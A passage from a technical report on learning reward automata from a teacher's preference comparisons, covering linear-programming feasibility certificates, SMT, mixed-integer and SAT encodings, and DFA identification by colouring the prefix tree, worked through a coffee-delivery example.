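A smaller margin would fix this example, but no single margin is small enough for all data. A safer method is to make the margin a variable *t*, keep the bound, and have the solver maximise *t* subject to *w*·(*n*(winner) − *n*(loser)) ≥ *t*. Rewards that fit all the strict verdicts exist if and only if the largest *t* is positive. A solver that rounds its arithmetic can return 0 when the largest *t* is tiny but positive. Hsiung and colleagues avoid rounding in Quintic by giving the solver exact fractions.

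Restricting rewards to between −1 and 1 excludes no automata once the margin is variable, because any solution can be scaled down to fit. Restricting them to between 0 and 1 excludes some, because *o* must have a negative reward if the teacher prefers ε to *o*. A finite list of permitted rewards, which Quintic uses, can exclude even more. If the only permitted rewards are 0 and 1, no automaton of any size fits the two verdicts about *a* and *b*. The first *b* must have reward 1, so the return of *bb* is at least 1, and the return of a single *a* cannot be higher than 1.

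### When no rewards fit

If the linear program has no solution, there is always a short explanation that a person can check by counting. It comes from a theorem that Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, dates to Paul Gordan in 1873. Applied to a finite list of strict comparisons, exactly one of the following is true:

- some rewards satisfy every comparison; or
- there are weights *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ, none negative and not all zero, for which Σ*p*ᵢ*n*(winnerᵢ) = Σ*p*ᵢ*n*(loserᵢ).

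In the second case, the weighted winners and the weighted losers use every arrow equally often. The weights are a certificate of contradiction, which proves that no rewards can work. If we multiply each inequality by its weight and add them up, the total must be positive, because every inequality is strict and at least one weight is positive. But the counts cancel, so the total is 0 whatever the rewards are.

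The converse has a short geometric proof. Treat each difference *n*(winner) − *n*(loser) as a point, and take the set of all weighted averages of these points. If there is no certificate, this set does not contain the origin. Let *w* be the point in the set closest to the origin. Every point *d* in the set satisfies *w*·*d* ≥ *w*·*w* > 0, since otherwise a small step from *w* towards *d* would get closer to the origin. The coordinates of *w* are therefore rewards that satisfy every comparison.

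For example, suppose a teacher prefers *aab* to *abb* and *b* to *a*, and the automaton has one state. The first pair has counts (2, 1) and (1, 2), so *a* must have a higher reward than *b*, but the second pair requires the reverse. Rewards of 1 for *a* and 0 for *b* satisfy the first comparison, and swapping them satisfies the second, but no rewards satisfy both. The certificate gives each comparison a weight of 1, since the winners, *aab* and *b*, contain two *a*'s and two *b*'s in total, and so do the losers, *abb* and *a*. Discounting does not remove the conflict, because it only multiplies the first difference by γ, and the differences then cancel with weights of 1 and γ.

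Some contradictions appear only when three verdicts are combined. Suppose the teacher prefers *a* to *bb*, *bbb* to *aa*, and *b* to ε. A one-state automaton can satisfy any two of these verdicts, but not all three. If we count the first verdict twice and the others once, the winners are *a*, *a*, *bbb* and *b*, and the losers are *bb*, *bb*, *aa* and ε. Each group has two *a*'s and four *b*'s, so their total rewards are equal, but the verdicts require the winners' total to be higher. A certificate never needs more comparisons than the number of unknown rewards plus one, so a one-state automaton with two events never requires more than three.

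Undiscounted counts are whole numbers, and Border gives a version of the theorem in which the weights are then whole numbers too. A certificate is therefore a list of verdicts, possibly with repeats. It can also include verdicts of "equal", whose weights can be positive or negative because an equation still holds when multiplied by a negative number, but at least one strict verdict must have a positive weight. For example, in a one-state automaton, a tie between *ab* and *a* means that *b* has zero reward, which contradicts a preference for *b* over ε.

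### What a second state changes

The contradiction between "*aab* over *abb*" and "*b* over *a*" disappears if the automaton can treat the first event differently from later ones. Let any event lead from the start state S to a second state T, and let every event in T stay there. The traces *aab* and *abb* differ only in their second event, which happens in T, so the first verdict requires *a* to pay more than *b* in T. The second verdict requires *b* to pay more than *a* in S. These conditions involve different rewards and cannot conflict. One solution has *b* pay 1 in S, *a* pay 1 in T, and everything else pay 0:

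| Trace | Rewards in order | Return |
|---|---|---|
| *aab* | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| *abb* | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *a* | 0 | 0 |

Two states are also enough when the rewards are on states. The automaton can switch between S and T at every *a*, stay in its current state at every *b*, and give a reward of 1 whenever it is in S. If we leave out the reward for the start, which is the same for every trace, the returns are 2 for *aab*, 0 for *abb*, 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*.

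A certificate thus usually rules out only one transition structure, so to prove that no two-state automaton fits some data, a learner must rule out every way of connecting two states. But a cycle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, rules out every structure, because each trace is preferred once and rejected once, and the counts cancel in any automaton. When rewards are unrestricted, such cycles, in which some of the links may be ties, are the only contradictions that more states cannot remove, because the prefix tree described in the introduction fits any data that has no such cycle.

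People give contradictory answers, and a linear program can allow for this by letting the loser of a comparison score higher than the winner by a limited amount. Kim and colleagues warn that minimising these errors can lead to useless rewards. With one state and the two conflicting verdicts above, the largest error is smallest when *a* and *b* have the same reward, for example zero, and the automaton then has no preference in either case. Kim and colleagues instead limit the error, starting with a large limit and reducing it until only trivial rewards, or none, remain. If expert runs are also available, they suggest choosing the permitted rewards that put the expert furthest ahead of a poor policy.

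### Many rewards fit the same verdicts

When some rewards fit, many others fit too, and which ones the user gets depends on the solver's objective. In the coffee example with a margin of 1, minimising the sum of the absolute values of the rewards gives the original automaton, *w* = (0, 0, 0, 1). Maximising the margin with rewards between −1 and 1 gives *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = −1 and *w*₄ = 1. This automaton also rewards picking up coffee and penalises arriving at the office without it.

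The second objective does not determine *w*₃, the reward for visiting the machine while already carrying coffee. The solver could return 1, and an agent might then earn more by returning to the machine repeatedly than by making deliveries. A sensible precaution is to set rewards to 0 on arrows that no trace in the data uses, or to ask the teacher about a trace that uses them.

More data would settle *w*₃, but some changes to the rewards don't affect the results of whole classes of comparisons. The table shows how three such changes affect the undiscounted return of a trace with *k* events. In the last row, φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state.

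| Change to every reward | Effect on the return | Comparisons that cannot detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number *c* | Multiplied by *c* | All |
| Add a constant *b* | Increases by *kb* | Between traces of equal length |
| Add φ(new state) − φ(old state) | Increases by φ(last state) − φ(start state) | Between traces that end in the same state |

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change which policy is best either. Adding a constant to every reward can, as the earlier example of an agent that avoids its goal showed. Knox and colleagues found this in grid worlds where reaching a goal ends the run. They learned rewards from comparisons of equal-length stretches, assuming that people compare sums of rewards, and the results were catastrophically poor unless they added a correction. This happened with both simulated and human preferences.

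The most direct way to detect the constant is to compare a trace *x* with the same trace followed by one more event. Without discounting, the two returns differ by the reward for that event, so the teacher's verdict shows whether that reward is positive, negative or zero. If the extra event is an idle step and the teacher calls the two traces equal, the reward for idling in the state reached after *x* must be 0.

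The third change moves rewards from one arrow to another. In the coffee automaton, let φ be 0 for N and *h* for H. The reward is then *h* for picking up coffee, 1 − *h* for delivering it, and still 0 on the other two arrows. Any trace that ends in N has delivered every coffee it picked up, so its return is the number of deliveries whatever *h* is. If the data contain only such traces, we cannot tell whether the teacher values the pickup or the delivery. The comparison of *co* with *oc* helps, because *oc* ends in H, but it only shows that *h* is less than 1.

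Whether this matters depends on how the agent's runs end. With *h* = 5, an agent with a fixed number of steps would benefit from finishing with an undelivered coffee. In an endless task with discounting, the corresponding change adds γφ(new state) − φ(old state) and never affects which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that it shifts the returns of all endless runs from the same start by the same amount. On finite traces its effect depends on length, as with the discounted class rewards in the previous section, so two traces must have the same length and the same last state for the change to shift their returns equally.

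### Why comparisons never fix the numbers

No number of comparisons can determine whether a delivery is worth 1 or 2, because doubling every reward doesn't change the result of any comparison. The only value that comparisons can determine is 0. If there are finitely many comparisons and none is a tie, they don't determine the ratios between rewards either. Each inequality then holds by a positive margin, so every reward can change slightly without violating any of them.

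Longer traces can narrow the ratios between rewards. In a one-state automaton, suppose five *a*'s are preferred to seven *b*'s, and three *b*'s to two *a*'s. Then the reward for *a* must be between 1.4 and 1.5 times the reward for *b*, and comparisons with more repetitions would shrink that range. A single tie can fix a ratio. If *a* ties with *bb*, the reward for *a* is exactly twice the reward for *b*.

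This only works if the events can occur together in one trace. In the gamble at the end of the previous section, each outcome ended the run, so no trace could contain both a win and a loss. If one could, comparing "win, lose" with the safe option would show whether the prize exceeds 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour determine everything about the rewards except their scale in some tasks, but in others determine only the order of the individual rewards and which of them are positive, negative or zero.

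To set the scale of the rewards, the teacher has to supply more than a verdict on each pair. The teacher could give a trace's actual value, as in the strong feedback of Remap and Quintic, or say how much better one trace is than the other. Kim and colleagues tried such graded answers in simulations that also used expert runs, and the learned rewards were better than with plain verdicts.

A learner can also get this information from a teacher's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues consider a teacher who errs more often when two returns are close, following a known formula. In the formula's simplest form, the teacher picks the better trace 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. By repeating each question enough times, the learner could work out the size of each difference from these percentages, so in theory such a teacher reveals more than one who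 never errs. But this result depends on the exact error formula and unlimited data. A linear program that treats each verdict as a fixed condition cannot use the error rates, and it has no solution if the teacher gives opposite answers about the same pair.

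## Unknown transitions: SMT and integer-programming encodings

When the transitions are unknown, the return of a trace is a sum of products of an unknown count and an unknown reward, so a linear program cannot express it. The encodings in this section fix the number of states, *k*, and avoid these products by describing the transitions with Boolean variables and connecting them to rewards with "if … then" conditions. The solver searches for the transitions and rewards together. If no automaton with *k* states fits the comparisons, the learner tries a larger *k*.

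### The conditions for *k* states

Number the states from 1 to *k*, with state 1 as the start. Let *p* be a prefix, meaning a node of the prefix tree, and let *pe* be the prefix that follows when event *e* comes next. The solver chooses values for four kinds of variables:

| Variable | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *d*(*i*, *e*, *j*) | true or false | event *e* leads from state *i* to state *j* |
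| *s*(*p*, *i*) | true or false | prefix *p* ends in state *i* |
| *r*(*i*, *e*) | number | the reward for event *e* in state *i* |
| *G*(*p*) | number | the return of prefix *p* |

For each state *i* and event *e*, exactly one of *d*(*i*, *e*, 1), …, *d*(*i*, *e*, *k*) must be true so that the automaton is deterministic.

The next conditions follow each prefix through the automaton. The empty prefix ends in state 1, so *s*(ε, 1) is true and *s*(ε, *i*) is false for every other state. For every branch of the prefix tree,

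if *s*(*p*, *i*) and *d*(*i*, *e*, *j*), then *s*(*pe*, *j*).

The return starts at *G*(ε) = 0 and grows along each branch:

if *s*(*p*, *i*), then *G*(*pe*) = *G*(*p*) + γᵐ*r*(*i*, *e*),

where *m* is the number of events in *p*. Since γ and *m* are known, γᵐ is an ordinary number and the equation is linear.

Each verdict then adds one constraint, *G*(*y*) > *G*(*x*) if the teacher prefers *y* to *x*, or *G*(*y*) = *G*(*x*) for a tie. SMT solvers accept strict inequalities, so the encoding needs no margin.

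These conditions allow *s*(*p*, *i*) to be true for a state that *p* does not end in. This is harmless because the variable for the real state must be true, so the real rewards always count, and an extra true variable only adds equations. If an automaton fits the data, the solver can set the extra variables to false.

The conditions on *d* and *s* come from published learners. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) writes them as SAT clauses. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) combines them with real-valued rewards, extending the encoding of Xu and colleagues. This report adds the running total *G* and the lines for verdicts to handle compared returns, so the published running times don't apply to this encoding. Quintic also gives a solver comparisons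 between sums of unknown rewards, but it gathers its data by querying a teacher.

### Two states for the coffee errand

In the coffee example, the teacher prefers *co* to *oc*, to *o* and to ε. The prefix tree has five nodes: ε, *c*, *o*, *co* and *oc*. With *k* = 2, the solver has 8 variables for arrows, 10 for the states that prefixes end in, 4 for rewards and 5 for returns. With γ = 1, the branch from *c* to *co* produces six conditions:

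- if *s*(*c*, 1) and *d*(1, *o*, 1), then *s*(*co*, 1);
- if *s*(*c*, 1) and *d*(1, *o*, 2), then *s*(*co*, 2);
- if *s*(*c*, 2) and *d*(2, *o*, 1), then *s*(*co*, 1);
- if *s*(*c*, 2) and *d*(2, *o*, 2), then *s*(*co*, 2);
- if *s*(*c*, 1), then *G*(*co*) = *G*(*c*) + *r*(1, *o*);
- if *s*(*c*, 2), then *G*(*co*) = *G*(*c*) + *r*(2, *o*).

The other three branches produce six conditions each. Determinism adds eight, the start adds three and the verdicts add three, for a total of 38.

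Each of the four arrows can end in either state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 transition structures. No trace in the data has more than two events, so only the destinations of the two arrows leaving state 1 affect the returns. Each row of the table therefore covers four structures. Rewards not listed in the last column are 0.

| Coffee in state 1 leads to | Office in state 1 leads to | Return of *co* | Return of *oc* | Rewards that fit |
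|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *r*(1, *c*) + *r*(1, *o*) | *r*(1, *o*) + *r*(1, *c*) | none |
| 2 | 1 | *r*(1, *c*) + *r*(2, *o*) | *r*(1, *o*) + *r*(1, *c*) | *r*(2, *o*) = 1 |
| 1 | 2 | *r*(1, *c*) + *r*(1, *o*) | *r*(1, *o*) + *r*(2, *c*) | *r*(1, *c*) = 1 |
| 2 | 2 | *r*(1, *c*) + *r*(2, *o*) | *r*(1, *o*) + *r*(2, *c*) | *r*(2, *o*) = 1 |

Twelve of the 16 structures fit the comparisons, and the solver may return any of the 12. The intended automaton is in the second row. The one in the third row rewards the agent for every coffee it collects until its first visit to the office, so the agent would get the most reward by collecting coffee and never delivering it.

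Suppose the teacher also says that *c* and ε are equal, because coffee is worth nothing until it arrives. The tree already has a node for *c*, so the only new line is *G*(*c*) = *G*(ε), which makes *r*(1, *c*) zero. In the third row, *co* beats *o* only if *r*(1, *c*) is positive, so that row is ruled out and eight structures remain.

### Proposing arrows and checking rewards

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver, which handles the true-or-false variables, with a solver for linear arithmetic. It does not go through the structures one at a time. With four states and five events, there would be 4²⁰ of them, about a trillion.

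The SAT solver chooses some or all of the transitions. These choices determine which of the conditional equations apply, leaving linear constraints on rewards for known transitions, as in the previous section. The arithmetic solver checks whether these constraints have a solution. If they don't, it identifies a small set of constraints that cannot all hold, using the same kind of certificate as in Gordan's theorem. The SAT solver then adds a clause that forbids the combination of choices that caused the conflict, and tries a different one.

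For the original three verdicts, suppose the first proposal sends both arrows from state 1 back to state 1. The arithmetic solver finds that *G*(*co*) and *G*(*oc*) are both *r*(1, *c*) + *r*(1, *o*), although the teacher prefers *co*. The other two arrows played no part in this, so the new clause is

not both *d*(1, *c*, 1) and *d*(1, *o*, 1).

This one clause excludes the first row of the table, which contains four of the 16 structures. With three states, it would exclude 81 of 729.

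The tie between *c* and ε allows a stronger clause. If coffee leads from state 1 back to state 1, then *G*(*co*) = *G*(*c*) + *r*(1, *o*) = *r*(1, *o*) = *G*(*o*), which contradicts the preference for *co* over *o*. This contradiction depends on only one transition, so the clause is "not *d*(1, *c*, 1)". It excludes half of the two-state structures and a third of the three-state ones.

In general, a clause that involves one arrow excludes 1/*k* of the possible structures, and a clause that involves three excludes 1/*k*³. Short traces use few arrows, so conflicts between them tend to be the most useful. A conflict between long traces may depend on nearly every arrow and exclude little more than the current proposal.

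Each clause excludes at least the proposal that failed the check, and the number of structures is finite, so the loop must end. It ends when a proposal passes the check or when the clauses exclude every structure. In the second case, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that no automaton with *k* states fits.

Some conflicts, such as cycles of preferences, involve no arrows. If the unsatisfiable core contains only verdicts, a larger *k* cannot resolve the conflict, and the user has to drop or recheck a verdict.

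### The mixed-integer version

A mixed-integer program needs the same conditions as linear inequalities, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Determinism and the paths of the prefixes become

- *d*(*i*, *e*, 1) + … + *d*(*i*, *e*, *k*) = 1;
- *s*(ε, 1) = 1, and *s*(*p*, 1) + … + *s*(*p*, *k*) = 1;
- *s*(*pe*, *j*) ≥ *s*(*p*, *i*) + *d*(*i*, *e*, *j*) − 1.

In the last line, the right side is 1 if prefix *p* ends in state *i* and event *e* leads from there to *j*, which forces *s*(*pe*, *j*) to be 1. Otherwise the right side is at most 0 and the line has no effect. Only the *d* variables need to be declared as integers, because once they are 0 or 1, these lines force every *s* to be 0 or 1 too.

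The conditional equation for the return needs a device known as a big-M constraint, after the large constant *M* in it:

−*M*(1 − *s*(*p*, *i*)) ≤ *G*(*pe*) − *G*(*p*) − γᵐ*r*(*i*, *e*) ≤ *M*(1 − *s*(*p*, *i*)).

If *s*(*p*, *i*) is 1, both limits are 0 and the equation must hold. If *s*(*p*, *i*) is 0, the limits are −*M* and *M*, and *M* should be large enough that they rule nothing out. This requires bounded rewards. As in the previous section, the rewards can stay between −1 and 1 if the solver maximises a margin *t*, subject to *G*(winner) − *G*(loser) ≥ *t*, and the learner accepts *k* states only when the largest *t* is positive.

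With these bounds, *M* = 2 is enough for traces of any length, because the quantity between the limits is the difference between two rewards, each from −1 to 1, multiplied by a discount of at most 1. A smaller *M* can exclude valid automata. For example, with *M* = 1 and no discounting, no event in the data could have a reward of 1 in one state and −1 in another.

A very large *M* also causes trouble, because these solvers work with rounded numbers. If a solver accepts 0.99999 as 1, then *M* = 100,000 allows an error of 1 in a reward, as large as the reward itself.

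Even with *M* = 2, the conditions are loose at the start of the search. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program, then splits the problem into cases wherever an arrow has a fractional value. If two states each receive half of an arrow, *s* can be ½ for both, and each affected equation can be off by 1. The early solutions therefore give little information about real automata.

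In the coffee example without the tie, the largest *t* is 0 for one state and 2 for two states. The structures in the second and fourth rows of the table reach 2. Those in the third row reach only 1, because *co* beats *o* by *r*(1, *c*). Maximising the margin therefore rules out the automaton that never needs a delivery in this example, but it is not guaranteed to do so with other data.

This program was also built for this report from standard modelling techniques. The mixed-integer model in *Learning Reward Machines* also finds a machine of limited size, but it uses an agent's observations instead of a teacher's comparisons.

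### The SAT version for a fixed list of rewards

If every reward comes from a short list, a SAT solver alone is enough. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues use a variable *o*(*i*, *e*, ρ), which is true if event *e* gives reward ρ in state *i*, and require exactly one ρ for each pair of state and event. Their training data includes the rewards, so the list contains the values that appear there. For each observed step, they add the clause "if *s*(*p*, *i*), then *o*(*i*, *e*, ρ)" for every state *i*.

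Comparisons also need totals. One way to add them is a variable *g*(*p*, *v*) for each value *v* that the return of *p* could take, with *g*(ε, 0) true and the condition

if *s*(*p*, *i*), *o*(*i*, *e*, ρ) and *g*(*p*, *v*), then *g*(*pe*, *v* + γᵐρ).

A preference for *y* over *x* forbids *g*(*y*, *v*) and *g*(*x*, *v*′) from both being true whenever *v* ≤ *v*′. If the permitted rewards are 0 and 1 and γ = 1, the traces *co* and *oc* can each have a return of 0, 1 or 2, so a preference for *co* over *oc* forbids six pairs of returns.

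This works best when returns are undiscounted sums of small whole numbers, because there are few possible returns. With rewards of 0 and 1, a trace of ten events has 11 possible returns without discounting but 1,024 with γ = 0.9. An "unsatisfiable" result proves only that no automaton with rewards from the list fits the comparisons.

### Learners that use other data

Most published learners of this kind use data other than comparisons. Xu and colleagues assume the learner sees the exact reward at every step, while Corazza and colleagues allow for noise in the rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses an expert's policy instead of rewards. The learner knows how the expert chooses actions after each history, and if the choices differ after two prefixes that lead to the same situation, the prefixes must end in different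 automaton states. The table shows what one piece of data adds to the encoding in each case, for every state *i*.

| Learner | One piece of data | Condition added |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | after *p*, event *e* paid ρ | if *s*(*p*, *i*), then *r*(*i*, *e*) = ρ |
| Corazza and colleagues | the same, with noise of at most η | if *s*(*p*, *i*), then \|*r*(*i*, *e*) − ρ\| ≤ η |
| Shehab and colleagues | the expert acts differently after *p* and *p*′ | not both *s*(*p*, *i*) and *s*(*p*′, *i*) |
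| Comparison of returns | *y* is better than *x* | *G*(*y*) > *G*(*x*) |

**Exact rewards.** JIRP, the method of Xu and colleagues, alternates between reinforcement learning and inference. The agent trains with its current reward machine until a run produces rewards that the machine does not predict. The learner adds this run to its data and infers a new smallest machine that fits. Deciding whether a machine with at most *k* states fits the data is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The paper says that the SAT approach does not scale to large problems, and its experiments use a faster method that starts with the prefix tree and merges states while the result still fits the data. In a driving task, the agent learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two standard methods were still earning almost nothing after up to two million. These results come from merging,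 which does not guarantee a smallest machine, so they are not evidence for the SAT encoding.

**Noisy rewards.** JIRP fails when rewards are noisy, because the same sequence of events can yield a reward of 0.95 on one run and 1 on the next, and no machine with fixed rewards can produce both. Even when the data contain no such conflict, the inferred machine grows to fit the noise. Corazza and colleagues assume a known limit η on the noise and use the SMT solver Z3 to solve the resulting constraints. On two noisy tasks, a mining game and a farming cycle, their method learned the best policy, while JIRP ran out of time. Without noise, the two methods did equally well.

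Their algorithm also uses a shortcut that could work for learning from comparisons. When a new trace contradicts the current machine, the algorithm first tries to repair the rewards without changing the transitions, and it searches for a new structure only if that fails. With comparisons, the repair means solving the linear program from the previous section. The repaired automaton is still minimal for the data, because adding comparisons cannot make a smaller automaton fit.

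The noise limit η leaves the rewards loosely determined. In an example from the paper, one event gives rewards between 0 and 1, another gives rewards between 10 and 100, and η is 45. Any value from −44 to 45 is then allowed for the first event. The algorithm sets each transition's reward to the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards observed on it. A learner that has only comparisons cannot compute this midpoint, because it observes no reward values.

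**Expert behaviour.** In the 2025 paper, Shehab and colleagues test their method on a 4 by 4 grid where an agent patrols four rooms in order. Histories of up to six steps gave 168,341 pairs of prefixes that had to end in different states, and Z3 solved the problem in 7 seconds. When the learner assumed that repeating a label never changes the state, 7,264 pairs were enough and the time fell to 0.8 seconds. In both cases the solver found only the true transition structure and versions of it with the states renumbered. The theory guarantees this result only for histories of 256 steps, which is the number of cells times the square of the number of automaton states.

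An expert's actions can also omit information that a comparison would supply. In one of the paper's block-stacking tasks, the agent must build two configurations in order and avoid a third. The expert acts at random after it has either succeeded or permanently failed. The data therefore don't distinguish success from failure, and the solver finds a three-state machine when the true one has four states. A teacher could show which outcome is better with a single comparison.

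In the 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues also drop the labelling function, so the solver must decide which label each grid cell carries. On the same patrol task, histories of up to nine steps produced about 414 million pairs, taking up 25 gigabytes. An active version of the method keeps a sample of the automata that still fit and looks for pairs of histories that half of the sample puts in the same state and half puts in different states. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the pair removes about half of the sample. Otherwise it removes nothing. This version needed about 292,000 pairs and half the computing time. The same rule could select comparisons, by asking the teacher about two traces that half of the remaining automata rank one way and half the other.

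All these encodings can fail if the labels are wrong. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which faulty sensors mark three cells as the office when only one is. No reward machine that reads those labels can reproduce the true rewards. With comparisons, the clearest symptom is a teacher who prefers one of two runs that have the same trace. That preference adds the constraint *G*(*x*) > *G*(*x*), which cannot be satisfied for any *k*.

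Parac and colleagues handle noisy labels by letting the automaton fail to match an example in exchange for a penalty. Each run is labelled only as having reached the goal, reached a dead end or stopped early, and the automaton should end in an accepting state, a rejecting state or neither, respectively. The solver minimises the length of the automaton's description plus the penalties for unmatched examples. MaxSMT could treat doubtful comparisons in the same way.

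**Hints.** The encodings can also include knowledge from outside the data. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues ask a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to draft an automaton showing which event sequences could earn a positive reward. Extra clauses then forbid positive rewards wherever the draft rules them out. If the agent's experience contradicts the draft, the algorithm prompts the model for a new one, up to a set number of times. In two simulated driving tasks, the hints made learning about 30% faster. A user learning from comparisons could add similar clauses, for example to forbid any positive reward after a crash.

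### Why a comparison carries less information

A learner can work out every comparison by adding up the rewards, but it cannot recover the rewards from the comparisons. Any automaton that reproduces the observed rewards also fits the comparisons between their returns. The smallest automaton for the comparisons therefore never has more states than the smallest for the rewards, and it may have fewer. In the coffee errand, reproducing the rewards takes two states, but with discounting a single state fits the three comparisons.

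Observed rewards also separate states more directly than comparisons do. Suppose the learner sees that *o* yields a reward of 0 and that *co* yields 0 and then 1. The office visit yields 0 after ε and 1 after *c*, so ε and *c* must end in different states, and the solver can immediately rule out *d*(1, *c*, 1). Knowing only that *co* beats *o* is not enough to rule it out, because a single state that rewards coffee would explain that preference. With comparisons, the solver could exclude this transition only after the teacher also said that *c* and ε are equal.

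The gap between observing rewards and comparing traces widens as traces get longer. A ten-event trace with observed rewards gives ten equations, each with one unknown once the state is known. Comparing two ten-event traces gives one inequality that can involve up to 20 different rewards. If the possible answers are "better", "worse" and "equal", one answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information.

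### Recent work with one side fixed

The search is hard because the automaton's transitions are unknown, not because the data are comparisons. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers rewards that depend only on the environment's current state and the agent's action, so there is no automaton to find. In polynomial time, its linear program either finds rewards that produce a desired ordering of runs or shows that none exist.

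Two recent papers use comparisons, but they don't search for a structure either. Alinejad and colleagues start with a known automaton and generate comparisons from it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) learns weights for a fixed list of features, using one linear inequality per comparison. It proves that comparisons narrow down the weights further than corrections or emergency stops do. Corrections only compare runs from the same starting state, and emergency stops only give information about the run that the person interrupts.

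## Encoding comparisons as an order on final states

If only the state in which a trace ends matters, the solver doesn't need to add up rewards. The variables *d*(*i*, *e*, *j*) for arrows and *s*(*p*, *i*) for the states in which prefixes end are the same as in the previous section, but the rewards, running totals and discount factor disappear. Each comparison becomes a condition on the two states where the better and worse traces end. With two states that either accept or reject, the coffee example needs 20 true-or-false variables and no numeric ones, compared with 18 true-or-false and nine numeric variables when using sums. A plain SAT solver can handle this, and it can use an encoding that researchers had already developed for a closely related problem.

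### Colouring the prefix tree

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has states that either accept or reject. DFA identification means finding the smallest DFA that accepts every trace labelled a success and rejects every trace labelled a failure. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, describe a method by Marijn Heule and Sicco Verwer that treats the problem as colouring the nodes of the prefix tree. Nodes with the same colour merge into one state of the DFA.

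Some nodes cannot share a colour. Suppose a teacher labels *co* (coffee, then office) a success and ε, *o* and *oc* failures. The node *co* must then differ in colour from the other three. The nodes ε and *c* must differ too. The event *o* leads from ε to *o* and from *c* to *co*, so merging ε and *c* would force *o* and *co* to merge, but *o* is a failure and *co* is a success. The consistency graph has an edge for every forbidden pair, so it has four edges here.

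A correct colouring of this graph may still not give an automaton. Two colours are enough for the graph, as the third column of the table shows, but they make ε and *o* the same state. The event *c* then leads from that state to both colour 2 (at node *c*) and colour 1 (at node *oc*), which a deterministic automaton does not allow. Three colours work and give the earlier automaton, with the states "start", "has coffee" and "delivered".

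| Node | Label | Two colours (fails) | Three colours (works) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | failure | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | none | 2 | 2 |
| *o* | failure | 1 | 1 |
| *co* | success | 2 | 3 |
| *oc* | failure | 1 | 2 |

The SAT formula therefore needs the conditions on arrows and paths from the previous section as well as the labels. Let *z*(*i*) be true if state *i* accepts. Each labelled trace *x* adds one condition for every state *i*:

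- if *x* is a success and *s*(*x*, *i*), then *z*(*i*);
- if *x* is a failure and *s*(*x*, *i*), then not *z*(*i*).

Ulyantsev and colleagues list nine types of clause. One type directly forbids two tree nodes joined by an edge in the consistency graph from sharing a state. The other clauses already imply this, but stating it can help the solver find a conflict sooner. The formula's size grows with the number of tree nodes times the square of the number of states.

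Later work has kept the colouring but changed other parts of the method. Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, look for several automata at once. All of them must accept each successful trace, and at least one must reject each failed trace. In their example, an agent has two ordering tasks to do in parallel. A single automaton for both needs nine states, but the method finds two small automata, one for each task, which are easier to read. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) proposes a more compact structure to replace the prefix tree in this method.

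The link with colouring also explains why the problem is hard. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (2026) conversely turns any graph-colouring problem into a DFA identification problem. DFA identification remains NP-complete even when the data are just the labelled prefixes of one string.

### The acceptance clause

Shah and colleagues add comparisons to this formula under the acceptance reading, in which a failure never beats a success. Suppose the teacher prefers *y* to *x*. For every pair of states *i* and *j*, the condition is

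if *s*(*x*, *j*) and *s*(*y*, *i*), then *z*(*j*) implies *z*(*i*).

If the worse trace *x* ends in state *j*, the better trace *y* ends in state *i*, and *j* accepts, then *i* must accept too. In SAT, this is the single clause "not *s*(*x*, *j*), or not *s*(*y*, *i*), or not *z*(*j*), or *z*(*i*)", where *s*(*x*, *j*) means that *x* ends in *j* and *z*(*j*) means that *j* accepts.

A ten-state automaton needs 90 of these clauses for each comparison, leaving out the ten with *i* = *j*, which are always true. Giving each compared trace its own variable *A*(*x*), true if the automaton accepts *x*, would require fewer clauses. It would take 20 for each trace and one for each comparison, "if *A*(*x*), then *A*(*y*)". The reduction is greatest when the same traces appear in many comparisons.

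The clause requires that if one state accepts, another must too, so it holds whenever every *z*(*i*) is true or every *z*(*i*) is false. Comparisons alone therefore cannot rule out an automaton that accepts everything or one that rejects everything, as the coffee example showed, so the learner also needs labels.

Once some traces are labelled, comparisons can determine the labels of others. If a trace succeeds, so does every trace the teacher prefers to it, and if a trace fails, so does every trace the teacher ranks below it. The three comparisons in the coffee example add no labels, because the teacher prefers *co* in all of them and has already labelled it a success. With only the labels "*co* succeeds" and "ε fails", a two-state automaton that accepts every non-empty trace fits the data. A comparison between two failing traces could add a label. If *oc* fails and the teacher prefers it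 to *o*, then *o* must also fail, and the learner doesn't need to ask for its label.

Shah and colleagues point out that if the learner knew the teacher's full ranking, it could find the boundary between failure and success by repeatedly halving the list. For 15 traces ranked without ties, the boundary has 16 possible positions, so the learner needs only four labels instead of 15. But sorting 15 traces takes at least 41 comparisons in the worst case, so the learner would make nearly four comparisons for each label it saved. A good learner has to choose comparisons that help it decide among the automata it is still considering.

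### Several ranked classes

With more than two classes, or a teacher whose strict preferences always reflect a difference in class, each state gets a rank and the condition becomes strict:

if *s*(*x*, *j*) and *s*(*y*, *i*), then rank(*i*) > rank(*j*).

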